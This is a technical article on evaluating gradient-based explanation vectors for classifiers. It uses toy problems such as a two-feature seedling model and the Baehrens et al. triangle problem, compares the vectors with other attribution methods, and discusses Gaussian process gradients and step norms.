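# Evaluating Gradient-Based Local Explanations for Classifiers on Toy Problems

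## Gradients as explanations of single classifications

A gradient-based local explanation explains one decision of a classifier by measuring how fast the classifier's output changes when each property of the input changes slightly. Properties with a large effect count as important for that decision. The idea resembles the sensitivity analysis long used by statisticians. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010) turned it into a procedure for explaining any type of classifier. Most methods at the time gave one explanation for a whole dataset. According to the paper, decision trees were the only classifiers that came with explanations of single cases.

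Gradient-based explanations are hard to check on a real classifier with hundreds of inputs, because nobody knows the correct explanation to compare them with. Toy problems have only two or three inputs, or a rule that the experimenter planted, so the experimenter can work out what a good explanation should look like before running the test.

### A classifier with two features

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the features of an input, and returns a label. Suppose a grower wants to predict whether a seedling will thrive from two features: x₁, the temperature, and x₂, the amount of water, both as deviations from the usual. Warm seedlings need extra water and cool ones need less, so a seedling does well when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. A classifier that fits this pattern could compute the score x₁x₂ and turn it into a probability of thriving:

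p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x₁x₂))

This p is the classifier's probability function. The label is "thrives" where p exceeds one half and "fails" elsewhere. This divides the plane of possible inputs into decision regions, with the warm-and-wet and cool-and-dry quarters labeled "thrives" and the other two labeled "fails". The regions meet along the two axes, where p is exactly one half, and these lines form the decision boundary.

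The gradient of p is the vector of its partial derivatives, one for each feature. Each component gives the rate at which the probability changes as that feature grows and the other stays put. In this case

∇p(x) = p(x)(1 − p(x)) · (x₂, x₁)

A seedling at (2, 0.5) is much warmer than usual and slightly wetter. Its probability of thriving is 0.73 and its gradient is (0.10, 0.39), so extra water would raise that probability about four times as fast as extra warmth. This gradient describes the effect of changing the input while the model's weights stay fixed. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) stresses how this differs from the gradients used to train a neural network, which describe the effect of changing the weights.

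Some authors differentiate the score instead of the probability. For a two-class model like this one, the choice affects only the length of the vector. The gradient of the score is (x₂, x₁), and ∇p is that vector multiplied by p(1 − p), which falls from 1/4 on the decision boundary to almost 0 where the classifier is nearly certain.

### The explanation vector

Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation vector twice. Their first definition concerns the Bayes classifier, the ideal rule that assigns every input to its most probable class under the true distribution of the data. Write g\*(x₀) for the label that this rule gives to the input x₀. The explanation vector is then the derivative of the probability that the true label Y is something else:

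ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g\*(x₀) | X = x), at x = x₀

The label g\*(x₀) stays fixed while x moves, so the vector points in the direction in which the probability that this label is wrong increases fastest. The definition works for any number of classes if the class probabilities are differentiable.

The second definition is for two classes and a model that someone has actually trained. It is simply the gradient of the probability function:

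η(x₀) = ∇p(x), at x = x₀

A positive component of η means that raising the feature makes the positive class more probable, whatever the input's current label, while a positive component of ζ means that raising the feature makes the current label less probable. The vectors for three seedlings are as follows, treating p as the true probability so that both definitions apply.

| Seedling | (x₁, x₂) | p | Label | η | ζ |
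|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, slightly wet | (2, 0.5) | 0.73 | thrives | (0.10, 0.39) | (−0.10, −0.39) |
| Warm, slightly dry | (2, −0.5) | 0.27 | fails | (−0.10, 0.39) | (−0.10, 0.39) |
| Cool, slightly dry | (−2, −0.5) | 0.73 | thrives | (−0.10, −0.39) | (0.10, 0.39) |

With two classes, ζ equals η for inputs with the negative label and −η for inputs with the positive label. In a plot, arrows for η point towards the positive class on both sides of a decision boundary, while arrows for ζ flip at the boundary because they point towards the other class on each side.

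The absolute size of a component measures the strength of the feature's influence, but only for small changes. For the first seedling, the predicted increase in probability from the gradient is 0.039 when x₂ rises by 0.1, and the true increase is 0.037. The same calculation for a rise of 2 gives a probability above 1.5, which is impossible. Size also depends on units. The component for water is a thousand times smaller if the grower records millilitres instead of litres. Baehrens and colleagues normalised their flower and chemistry data by the mean and variance of the training set, which puts the features on a common scale. The whole vector points in the direction of steepest ascent, so it covers changes to several features at once, whereas the other methods they discuss change one feature at a time or leave out a set of features.

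The true distribution that the first definition needs is known only for toy problems, and some classifiers output a label with no usable probability. For such classifiers, Baehrens and colleagues estimate the class probabilities from the labels. They have the classifier label a set of points, place a small bell curve on each point, and compare the summed heights of the curves for each class. This gives a Parzen window estimate, which they can differentiate. The estimate depends only on the classifier's labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations even if they work quite differently inside.

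### Local explanations and global rankings

An explanation vector applies to one input, while a global ranking of features, such as feature selection produces, applies to the whole dataset. Local effects can cancel out when they are averaged over the dataset. For example, the water component of η is +0.39 for the warm, slightly wet seedling and −0.39 for the cool, slightly dry one. If the grower's data fill the four quarters of the plane evenly, the water and temperature components both average zero. Averaging their absolute values instead gives a tie between the features, although water counts four times as much as temperature for each of the three seedlings in the table. Similarly, in the triangle problem of Baehrens and colleagues, both features are equally important overall, but the classification along two of the triangle's edges depends almost entirely on one of them.

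The same thing happens in real data. Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model that learns a smooth score from examples, to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations in DNA. They used 2,000 training compounds described by 142 features, each a count of a molecular substructure. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 test compounds and ranked the features by their average component in these vectors. Nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to be mutagenic ranked near the top, and five known to counteract mutagenicity had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

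Epoxides are one of the mutagenic substructures, and almost all non-steroid compounds that contain one had a positive component for it in their explanation vectors. Almost all steroids with an epoxide had a component just below zero. This exception to the global trend is correct, since toxicologists had described the immunity of steroids to epoxides in 1983. The explanation vectors also suggested that steroids have a weaker immunity to a second substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine. This second immunity had no known earlier discussion in the pharmaceutical literature, so it is a hypothesis about chemistry and cannot count as evidence that the method works.

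### The gradient among other attribution methods

The explanation vector is one of many feature attributions, which are explanations that give each feature a number. Four others appear repeatedly in tests on toy problems.

- Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*: it fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on perturbed copies of the input, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation.
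- Shapley-value attribution, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed into the SHAP method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, credits a feature with the change in output when it joins a set of other features, in a weighted average over all such sets.
- Input times gradient multiplies each component of the gradient by the value of the feature, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.
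- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual one and multiplies each component by the distance that the feature has travelled.

These methods can disagree even about the seedling at (2, 0.5), whose score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The gradient of the score is (0.5, 2), with the larger value for water. Input times gradient gives (1, 1), which weights both features equally. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives (½, ½), and so does the Shapley value if absent features take the value zero. For each of these last two methods, the values sum to the score, a property called completeness. The gradient isn't meant to sum to the score, because it measures sensitivity at a point, while the other methods divide an output among the features.

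For this reason, *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) treats plain gradients as measures of output sensitivity and not as attributions in the classical sense, while noting that the literature often groups the two together. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make much the same distinction, but with confusing terms. They call an attribution "local" if it describes infinitesimal changes and "global" if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline, even though both concern a single input. Their example models future capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is always larger for the second. But an investor who puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second gets 1,050 from the first and only 100 from the second. Which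 investment matters more depends on whether the investor wants to know where to put additional money or which investment produced more of the capital.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), places the plain gradient among the methods that need the least computation, since it takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. The gradient assigns zero to any feature the model does not use, and it gives the same attributions for any two models that compute the same function. However, it lacks completeness, and it can assign zero to a feature whose change from the baseline altered the prediction, because the output may be flat at the input. Integrated gradients fixes both problems but requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the attributions. For the score x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that moving the baseline from (0,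 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions from (½, ½) to (0, 1).

The plain gradient is still worth studying, partly because many other attributions depend on it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any attribution with the common properties of completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals input times gradient plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for linear models and small for sufficiently smooth ones, but it is not always negligible. For the seedling's score, it is the whole difference between (1, 1) and (½, ½).

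### Toy problems and two kinds of ground truth

Disagreement of this sort is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. On a real model it is hard to tell which explanation is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues considered deleting the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the score falls, but the score might fall because the damaged image is unlike the training data. They also considered checking whether the highlighted pixels lie inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but the surroundings can properly contribute, as a leaf does to the recognition of a butterfly. They could not think of a test that distinguished a bad explanation from a bad model or from damage to the data, so they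 turned to axioms.

Toy problems are another solution. With two features, an experimenter can plot the whole probability function and see which way it slopes at any point. With more features, the experimenter can still write the labelling rule and design the data so that removing or changing a feature leaves a normal input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) bases its tests on data designed this way, because in natural data a removed feature needs a replacement value, and the resulting input may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

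They also separate two meanings of "the correct explanation". Data ground truth is a feature's importance in the process that generated the data and labels. Model ground truth is its importance in the computation of the model being explained, even if the model depends on something spurious.

The seedlings example shows how much an explanation of the model can differ from an explanation of the true situation. Suppose the grower fits a linear classifier, logistic regression, to data spread evenly over the four quarters. No straight line separates the classes, and the best fit is a probability of one half everywhere, so the explanation vectors are all zero. They describe the model correctly, since neither feature affects its output, but are useless for understanding what seedlings need. Baehrens and colleagues accept this consequence of their second definition, under which the gradient explains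 the model even where the model's error is large.

Many tests with synthetic data judge explanations against the rule used to label the data. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects that a trained network may not use the features in that rule. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives cases in which importance scores derived from the rule contradict the decision plane of the model trained on its labels. A method can then score worse for describing the model accurately. Researchers disagree about which ground truth an explanation should match, especially for features that help a model without carrying any information about the class.

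Even a highly accurate classifier may not use the same features as the labelling rule. If the grower had two thermometers that always agreed, a classifier could depend on either one, or on both, and make exactly the same predictions on every seedling in the data. The labelling rule might use only the first thermometer, but an explanation that attributed a prediction to the second could still be correct about the model, and we could not tell this from the model's accuracy.

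## The triangle problem: which feature matters where

Baehrens and colleagues introduced explanation vectors with a toy problem that has two features, both between 0 and 1. Training points inside a right-angled triangle have the label +1, and the points around it have the label −1. Two of the triangle's edges are parallel to the axes, and the hypotenuse is diagonal.

The correct explanations for the triangle are easy to work out in advance. Near the vertical edge, a small horizontal move can take an input across the boundary, but a small vertical move only shifts it along the edge, so only the horizontal feature should matter. For the same reason, only the vertical feature should matter near the horizontal edge. Near the hypotenuse, a small move along either axis can cross the boundary, so both features should matter. If a classifier has learned the triangle well, its explanation vectors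 should follow this pattern.

### The gradient of a Gaussian process classifier

Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier on the points. Instead of choosing a single score function, this kind of model spreads probability over many possible ones. After training, the score at an input x therefore has a mean f(x) and a variance v(x), and the variance is large where few training points are nearby. The mean is a weighted sum over the training points xᵢ:

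f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The αᵢ are learned weights. The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, and for the triangle it was the RBF kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−w‖x − x′‖²), a bell curve that gets narrower as w grows. Baehrens and colleagues tuned the model's parameters by gradient ascent on the evidence, which is the probability that the model assigns to the training labels. The exact distribution of the scores has no closed formula in classification, so they approximated it with a method called expectation propagation. The probability function is then

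p(x) = ½ erfc( −f(x) / (√2 · √(1 + v(x))) )

where erfc is the complementary error function. Equivalently, p(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of f/√(1 + v). It exceeds one half wherever the mean score is positive, and a larger variance pulls it back towards one half. For example, a mean score of 2 gives a probability of 0.98 if the variance is 0 but only 0.84 if the variance is 3.

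Differentiating p gives the explanation vector:

∇p = [exp(−f² / (2(1 + v))) / √(2π)] · [∇f / √(1 + v) − ½ · f / (1 + v)^(3/2) · ∇v]

The factor in front is largest on the decision boundary, where f is zero and the classifier is least certain. It shrinks the whole vector where the classifier is confident.

Inside the second pair of brackets, ∇f/√(1 + v) is the mean term, which follows the slope of the mean score. With the RBF kernel, the slope along feature j is

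∂f/∂xⱼ = −2w Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²)(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)

Each training point with a positive weight adds a small vector directed towards it, and each one with a negative weight adds a small vector directed away from it. A point contributes most when it is 1/√(2w) from the input, and its contribution fades quickly beyond that distance, so the mean term depends mostly on nearby training points.

The rest of the bracket is the variance term, which captures the effect of moving towards or away from the training data. The variance is v(x) = k(x, x) − k\*ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k\*. Here k\* lists the similarities between x and the training points, K holds the similarities among the training points, and Σ is a diagonal matrix that comes from the approximation. With the RBF kernel k(x, x) is always 1, so only the other part changes with x:

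∂v/∂xⱼ = −2 k\*ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹ ∂k\*/∂xⱼ

Moving towards higher variance brings the probability closer to one half, raising it in a negative decision region and lowering it in a positive one. The variance term is zero on the decision boundary because f is zero there.

The variance term can change which feature looks more important. Suppose an input has f = −2, v = 0.5, ∇f = (0.5, 1) and ∇v = (1, 0). The mean score is twice as sensitive to the second feature as to the first. But the explanation vector is about (0.100, 0.086), which is larger for the first feature because increasing that feature moves the input away from the training data. For a Gaussian process classifier, the gradients of the score and of the probability can therefore have different directions, whereas in the seedling example they differed only in length.

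### What the explanation vectors showed

Baehrens and colleagues plotted the explanation vectors across the square and found the expected pattern. One feature dominated almost completely along the two edges parallel to the axes. Both features contributed at the corners and along the hypotenuse, where the vectors pointed diagonally into the triangle. The vectors were longest where the classifier changed from the negative to the positive class. Scaling all the arrows to the same length revealed some vectors near the borders of the plot that pointed away from the triangle but had been too short to see.

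Ranking the two features equally is correct globally, because accurate classification over the whole square needs both equally. But that ranking doesn't help explain an input next to the vertical edge, where the label depends on only one feature.

### A triangle classifier to check by hand

The paper presents its result as plots, without numbers. A simpler classifier of the same shape, which is not from the paper and needs no training, lets us calculate the vectors directly. With s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, let

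p(x) = s(10x₁) · s(10x₂) · s(10(1 − x₁ − x₂))

Each factor is close to 1 on the inner side of one edge and close to 0 on the outer side. The product is therefore high only inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If s₁, s₂ and s₃ stand for the three factors, the gradient is

∂p/∂x₁ = 10p(s₃ − s₁) and ∂p/∂x₂ = 10p(s₃ − s₂)

| Position | (x₁, x₂) | p | Explanation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
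| Middle of the vertical edge | (0, 0.5) | 0.49 | (2.43, 0) |
| Middle of the horizontal edge | (0.5, 0) | 0.49 | (0, 2.43) |
| Middle of the hypotenuse | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.49 | (−2.43, −2.43) |
| Right-angled corner | (0, 0) | 0.25 | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Lower right corner | (1, 0) | 0.25 | (−1.25, 0) |
| Upper left corner | (0, 1) | 0.25 | (0, −1.25) |
| Centre | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.90 | (0, 0) |

The results on the three edges match the finding of Baehrens and colleagues. The change from one dominant feature to two is gradual. At (0, 0.3), well up the vertical edge, the vector is (2.37, 0.22), so the first feature counts almost eleven times as much as the second. At (0, 0.1), close to the corner, it is (1.83, 0.98). At the centre the vector is zero because p peaks there, although both features clearly matter for the label.

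The corners match only in part. At the right-angled corner both features contribute equally, but at (1, 0) the second feature has no influence. Increasing x₂ there moves the input inwards across the horizontal edge and outwards across the hypotenuse. The two effects cancel exactly because this classifier's probability falls off √2 times as steeply across the hypotenuse as across the other edges. If we replace the 10 in the third factor with 10/√2, all three edges are equally steep and the vector at (1, 0) becomes (−0.88, 0.37). Both features then contribute, though the first contributes 2.4 times as much.

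The result at the corners depends on the steepness of the model as well as the shape of the triangle. An RBF kernel with a single width treats all directions alike, which probably explains why both features appeared at every corner in the original plots. The result along the edges is more robust, because changing the steepness of the hypotenuse barely affects a point in the middle of the vertical edge.

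### Why global rankings miss the pattern

The usual way to rank features in a Gaussian process model is automatic relevance determination, which *Sparsity by Default* (2026) reviews. The kernel gets a separate lengthscale for each feature, roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably along that feature. The reciprocal of the lengthscale is the feature's relevance score. Seitz (2025) points out in *Integrated Gradient Attribution for Gaussian Processes with Non-Gaussian Likelihoods* that these scores are the same for every input. Swapping the two features leaves the triangle in the table unchanged, so a model that fits it well should have two nearly equal lengthscales.

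Lengthscales have drawbacks even for ranking features globally. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, instead ranked features using the model's predictions near the training points. On synthetic and real data, the features selected this way varied less and gave better predictions than those selected by automatic relevance determination, which ranks features by lengthscale.

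Averaging the explanation vectors instead would let slopes of opposite sign cancel, as they did for the seedlings. The probability rises on one side of the triangle and falls on the other, so both components average about zero over a large square around the triangle, even though the two features alone determine the label.

Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences*, measured how much this cancellation distorts feature rankings in a regression problem where the true ranking is known. They simulated ten features whose effects had the same shape but strengths from 1 to 10, and repeated the simulation 500 times. When the effects were linear, averages of signed and absolute derivatives ranked the features equally well. When the effects rose and fell, as in sin(3x), the absolute averages did as well as the paper's own method, but the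 signed averages had a ranking error about 20 points higher on the paper's scale. Signed averages are therefore reasonable only for features that mostly move the output in one direction.

### Explanations of a model that is wrong

In an appendix, Baehrens and colleagues varied the kernel and the training data to see how the vectors behave in more difficult cases.

With a linear kernel, the classifier could not represent the triangle. Its plotted probabilities ran from about 0.1 to 0.5, and the explanation vectors reflected this misfit. A linear kernel gives the mean score the same slope at every input, so the mean term cannot distinguish one edge from another. For example, a linear classifier fitted to the triangle in the table, with points spread evenly over the square from −0.5 to 1.5, would give both features the same negative weight. The weights are equal by symmetry and negative because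 the triangle lies towards the lower left of the square. This direction is right for the hypotenuse, but in the middle of the vertical edge the first component should be positive and the second zero.

The rational quadratic kernel, a mixture of RBF kernels of different widths, can represent the triangle. Baehrens and colleagues deliberately chose a poor value for one of its parameters, which produced small bumps in the probability surface. The explanation vectors fluctuated at these bumps but still showed a clear trend towards the triangle, with both features contributing at the corners and along the hypotenuse.

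The vertical axis of that plot runs only from 0.303 to 0.3042, which the paper does not comment on. The model gave almost the same probability to every input and would have labelled all of them negative, yet its arrows looked much like those of a good classifier. A sensible pattern of arrows is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the task.

When Baehrens and colleagues added two outliers, mislabelled or misplaced points, to the data, the probability surface bent around them, which distorted the explanation vectors nearby. The kernel width determined how far the distortion reached. Baehrens and colleagues add that gradients are more sensitive to a nearby outlier than the prediction is. For example, a single training point with weight 1 and an RBF kernel with w = 50 changes the mean score by at most 1, but at a distance of 0.1 it changes the slope by about 6. A much wider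 kernel would make the effect on the slope small, but it could not follow the edges of the triangle.

As a remedy, they proposed averaging the explanation vectors over a window, a square or hypercube centred on the input, but they did not report results for it. Researchers have used similar smoothing for neural networks. The average slope over an interval is the change in probability from one end to the other, divided by the interval's length. If the bump from an outlier lies entirely inside the window, the probability rises and falls back by the same amount, so the bump adds nothing to the average.

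In the hand-worked classifier, the explanation depends on the size of the window. At the middle of the vertical edge, a window that extends 0.1 in each direction changes the vector only from (2.43, 0) to about (2.22, −0.01). Extending the window to 0.5 in each direction gives about (0.43, −0.15). The second feature then seems to have a negative influence, because the window includes parts of the other edges. A window wide enough to remove a large disturbance can also remove the local differences that made the explanation useful.

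Another variation tested curved boundaries. The vectors accurately followed the edge of a round region of negative points surrounded by positive ones. Around an ideal circle, they would point straight out from the centre, so the dominant feature would alternate between the two, and a global ranking would again give a tie. The data also had a thin ridge of single positive points. The classifier put small valleys between these points, and the vectors reproduced them, even though the valleys came from how the model joined up sparse data.

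Baehrens and colleagues used the same data to test explanations based on Parzen window estimates. They trained a support vector machine, which has no built-in class probabilities, and approximated its labels with a Parzen window estimate. With a window width of 0.1, the vectors inside each class correctly pointed towards the other class. With a width of 1.0, the vectors pointed in only two directions, and those for negative points on the left and at the bottom were wrong. The error came from the estimate, since the classifier had not changed.

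The paper draws the same lesson from several of these cases: the gradient explains the model, whether or not the model is right. The triangle problem can therefore test whether the model's local slope agrees with our idea of which feature matters. When the model fits the triangle well, the two agree along the edges but not at the centre. The problem can't reveal an error in the gradient as a description of the local slope, because the gradient is that slope by definition.

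### Later work on Gaussian process gradients

A second toy problem with two features gave a less favourable result. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019) drew points from a standard normal distribution and shifted them along the first feature for class 1 and along the second feature for class 2. They then looked for small changes to an input that would change its label. At one test point, the gradient led away from the decision boundary, so an attack that followed it never changed the label, however large a change it was allowed to make. Their own method computes guaranteed bounds on the highest and lowest probability in a neighbourhood, splitting the neighbourhood into smaller pieces until the bounds are tight. This method found nearby inputs with the other label.

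Averaging local explanations made the problem worse. Blaas and colleagues applied LIME, which fits a local linear model, to 50 random test points. In the averaged results, class 1 appeared to go with low values of the first feature and high values of the second, the opposite of the truth. Their own measure compares the extreme probabilities within a distance γ above and below a feature's current value. It gave nearly the same reversed answer as LIME when γ was small, but the correct answer when γ = 2. On a dataset of spam emails, where the classifier was close to linear, the local and global results agreed.

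The reversal probably occurs because the probability from a Gaussian process classifier returns to one half beyond the training data. On the outer side of a class, the slope then points back towards the centre of the class. Each local slope can be correct near its input while the average gives the wrong global direction. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021), a longer paper that reuses the same two datasets, also warns that linear approximations can mislead in a global analysis. Its alternative has formal guarantees because it uses the equations of the Gaussian process, whereas LIME uses only the model's outputs.

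Other researchers have asked how an explanation should reflect the model's uncertainty. Instead of differentiating a single prediction, Paananen and colleagues measure how fast the whole predictive distribution changes as a feature changes. In regression, this gives less weight to slopes where predictions are very uncertain, and it can also register a feature that changes only the uncertainty. It makes less difference in a two-class problem, where the predictive distribution has just one parameter, p. Their measure then reduces to

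|∂p/∂xⱼ| / √(p(1 − p))

The denominator is the same for every feature, so the features at any one input rank in the same order as in the explanation vector. Only comparisons between inputs change. In the hand-worked triangle, moving from the middle of the vertical edge to (−0.3, 0.5), well outside the triangle, makes the first component of the explanation vector 5.4 times smaller but the measure of Paananen and colleagues only 2.3 times smaller.

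The slope is also uncertain, because the model spreads probability over many score functions with different slopes. The derivative of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024) uses this fact to prove that, in regression, integrated gradients, which average the slope between a baseline and the input, also follow a Gaussian process. Each attribution therefore has a mean and a variance, with exact formulas for common kernels. The variance is zero when a feature equals its baseline value and generally grows as the feature moves away from it.

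Seitz extends integrated gradients to classifiers. Converting scores to probabilities makes the full distribution of the attributions intractable, so he calculates only their mean. For the type of classifier used in the triangle problem, each term in his sum along the path is the gradient formula of Baehrens and colleagues in different notation. The sigmoid and softmax functions, which are other common ways to convert scores to probabilities, need further approximations.

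His derivation also shows that the explanation vector of a Gaussian process classifier, which is the gradient of the average probability, equals the average of the gradients over all score functions possible under the model. Two inputs can thus have the same explanation vector even if the possible gradients nearly agree at one input and vary widely at the other. Seitz leaves measuring this uncertainty to future research. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) obtains local and global attributions with uncertainties, but for Shapley values and only for models with a special additive structure.

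### From the triangle to mutagenic compounds

The local pattern seems to carry over to real data in the mutagenicity study of Baehrens and colleagues. They trained and tested a classifier on results of the Ames test, a standard laboratory test, for 6,512 compounds. It reached an area under the curve of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nine of the ten toxic substructures had mostly positive gradients and ranked near the top, with an average rank of 19 among the 142 features. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, probably because very few of the training compounds contained it. Steroids were the local exception, much as one edge of the triangle differs from another. The distribution of epoxide gradients differed much more between steroids and other compounds than between a random group of compounds and the rest (a divergence of 23.1 against 11.1), and ten further random splits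 of the data confirmed the study's results. Small gradients alone would be ambiguous, since a classifier that is nearly certain about steroids would have small gradients for every feature. But almost all the epoxide gradients for steroids were slightly below zero, and certainty alone cannot make a positive gradient negative. Steroids are known to be immune to epoxides, which supports this exception, but most of the other local differences in the 4,512 test explanations could not be checked against an established answer.

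## Scaling explanation vectors to unit length

Baehrens and colleagues plotted unit-length explanation vectors for the triangle problem, so all the arrows have the same length. Dividing an explanation vector g by its length |g| gives the unit-length vector, which keeps only the direction of g. For the warm, slightly wet seedling, g is (0.10, 0.39) and |g| is 0.41, so the unit-length vector is about (0.24, 0.97).

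### The steepest small step

Baehrens and colleagues derive the unit-length vector from a question: which step of length one changes the prediction most? For a two-class model, this means finding the step ε that maximises

p(x₀ + ε) − p(x₀), subject to ‖ε‖ = 1

Near x₀ we can replace the probability function with its tangent. If u is a direction of length one and t is a small distance, then

p(x₀ + tu) − p(x₀) ≈ t (g · u) = t |g| cos θ

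where θ is the angle between u and g. The cosine is largest when θ is zero, so the best direction is u = g/|g|. Along it the probability rises at the rate |g|. The unit-length vector therefore gives the most effective way to move, and the discarded length gives the effect of moving that way.

The tangent is accurate only for small steps, so a unit-length explanation vector should not be read as a step of length one. At (0, 0.5), the middle of the vertical edge in the hand-worked triangle classifier, the unit-length vector is (1, 0). A step of length one from there crosses the triangle to (1, 0.5), and the probability falls from 0.49 to 0.007. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, avoid this problem by defining the steepest direction in the limit where the step shrinks to zero.

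Baehrens and colleagues tried longer steps on images of handwritten digits. They trained a support vector machine to tell twos from eights, then changed each digit in equal steps along its explanation vector, without recalculating the vector after each step. Some twos gained the missing strokes and came to look like eights, but some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep inside the cluster of eights.

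### Other measures of length

The vector g/|g| is the answer only if we measure the step by ordinary Euclidean length. Other measures give other best steps for the same seedling:

| Length of a step (u₁, u₂) | Best step of length one | Rate of increase in p |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm: √(u₁² + u₂²) | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.41 |
| Maximum norm: the larger of \|u₁\| and \|u₂\| | (1, 1) | 0.49 |
| Sum norm: \|u₁\| + \|u₂\| | (0, 1) | 0.39 |

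Under the maximum norm, each feature can move by up to one unit regardless of the others, so every feature moves a full unit in the helpful direction and only the signs of the gradient remain. Under the sum norm, the features share one unit of total movement, and the best plan gives all of it to the feature with the steepest slope. A grower who can adjust heat and water independently is in the first situation, and one who has to divide an hour's work between them is closer to the second. In optimisation, *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) matches the Euclidean, maximum and sum norms to gradient descent, sign gradient descent and coordinate descent, respectively.

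The maximum and sum norms don't always give a unique answer. According to *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025), a feature with zero slope can take any value from −1 to 1 under the maximum norm, and any mixture of tied features is equally good under the sum norm. In the middle of the triangle's vertical edge, where the second feature has no influence, the maximum norm allows (1, 1) as well as (1, 0). In the middle of the hypotenuse, where the features matter equally, the sum norm allows (−1, 0), which would suggest that only the first feature matters. The Euclidean norm gives a unique answer whenever the gradient is not zero.

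A fourth measure of length accounts for how features vary together. If S is the covariance matrix of the data, the length of a step u is √(uᵀS⁻¹u). This makes a step shorter when it follows the usual pattern of the data than when it goes against it. Surace and colleagues give the general rule that the steepest direction is proportional to the vector of partial derivatives, g, multiplied by the inverse of the matrix that defines the length. Here that matrix is S⁻¹, so the steepest direction is proportional to Sg.

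Suppose temperature and water each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8, because warm places in the grower's field are usually wet. The seedling's gradient is proportional to (1, 4), and multiplying by S gives (4.2, 4.8). The model is still four times as sensitive to water as to temperature, but the steepest direction now raises both features almost equally. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) describes this kind of direction as an ordinary gradient after a change of variables. Here the new variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

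The direction Sg depends on both the data and the model. If the model ignored temperature, its gradient would be proportional to (0, 1), but Sg would be proportional to (0.8, 1), which gives temperature a large weight. This is a fault if we want to explain the model alone. However, researchers have also proposed multiplying by S to handle suppressor variables, which are features that help a model without carrying any information about the class.

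The choice of norm also matters when summarising slopes over a whole dataset. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2023) changes one feature at every data point and defines the model's sensitivity as the largest change in output per unit of perturbation. For a model with a single output, different norms give different averages of the absolute slopes, from the ordinary mean to the maximum. These averages can rank features differently. Suppose one feature has a slope of 1 everywhere, and another has a slope of 10 for 5% of inputs and 0 for the rest. The first feature has the larger mean (1 against 0.5), but the second has the larger root mean square (2.2 against 1) and the larger maximum. The paper plots the whole family of averages as a curve, so that a feature with a strong effect in a small region remains visible.

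### What equal lengths hide

The arrows pointing away from the triangle were visible only in the equal-length plot and were clearest in the right-hand corner of the square. They appear because a Gaussian process classifier's kernel similarities fall to zero far from its training data. The mean score also falls to zero there, so the probability returns to one half.

A single cluster of negative points is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the mean score is −2k and the variance is 1 − 0.8k², where k is the similarity to the cluster. The probability of the positive class rises from 0.03 at the cluster, where k = 1, to 0.44 where k = 0.1 and 0.494 where k = 0.01. The gradient therefore points away from the data, even if there are no positive points in that direction. It shrinks quickly with distance because the kernel flattens out, but scaling makes the arrow as long as one at the edge of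 the triangle.

Baehrens and colleagues argue that this behaviour doesn't prevent anyone from finding the most influential features, because the partial derivatives involved are so small. Their argument holds for comparisons across inputs that use the true lengths, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which component is larger at a single input in the corner, because that depends on how the model extrapolates.

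The hand-worked triangle classifier has no such reversal, but scaling also removes a large difference in gradient length there. The gradient is (2.43, 0) at (0, 0.5), on the vertical edge, and (0.00045, 0.000003) at (−1, 0.5), far to the left. The first is about 5,400 times as long, yet the unit-length vectors are nearly identical, (1, 0) and (1.00, 0.007). A small move to the right changes the label at the first point but has almost no effect at the second.

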